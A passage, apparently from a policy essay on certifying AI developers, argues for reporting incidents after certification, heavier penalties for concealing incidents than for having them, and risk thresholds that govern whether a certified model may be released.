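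Developers should also be required to report what happens after certification, including incidents inside the company and models that failed the tests. Otherwise the records will show which steps developers took but not which ones worked. The penalty for hiding an incident should be heavier than the penalty for having one, because a developer that expects to lose its certificate after every honest report will avoid reporting.

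Finally, the certificate should not automatically entitle the developer to deploy the model. If the states agreed to accept a risk of up to 17 per cent, the developer could release the model in the example only with attestation, which lowers the estimated risk from 18 per cent to 16.2. If they would accept no more than 10 per cent, the developer could not release the model even after proving that it had followed every step.
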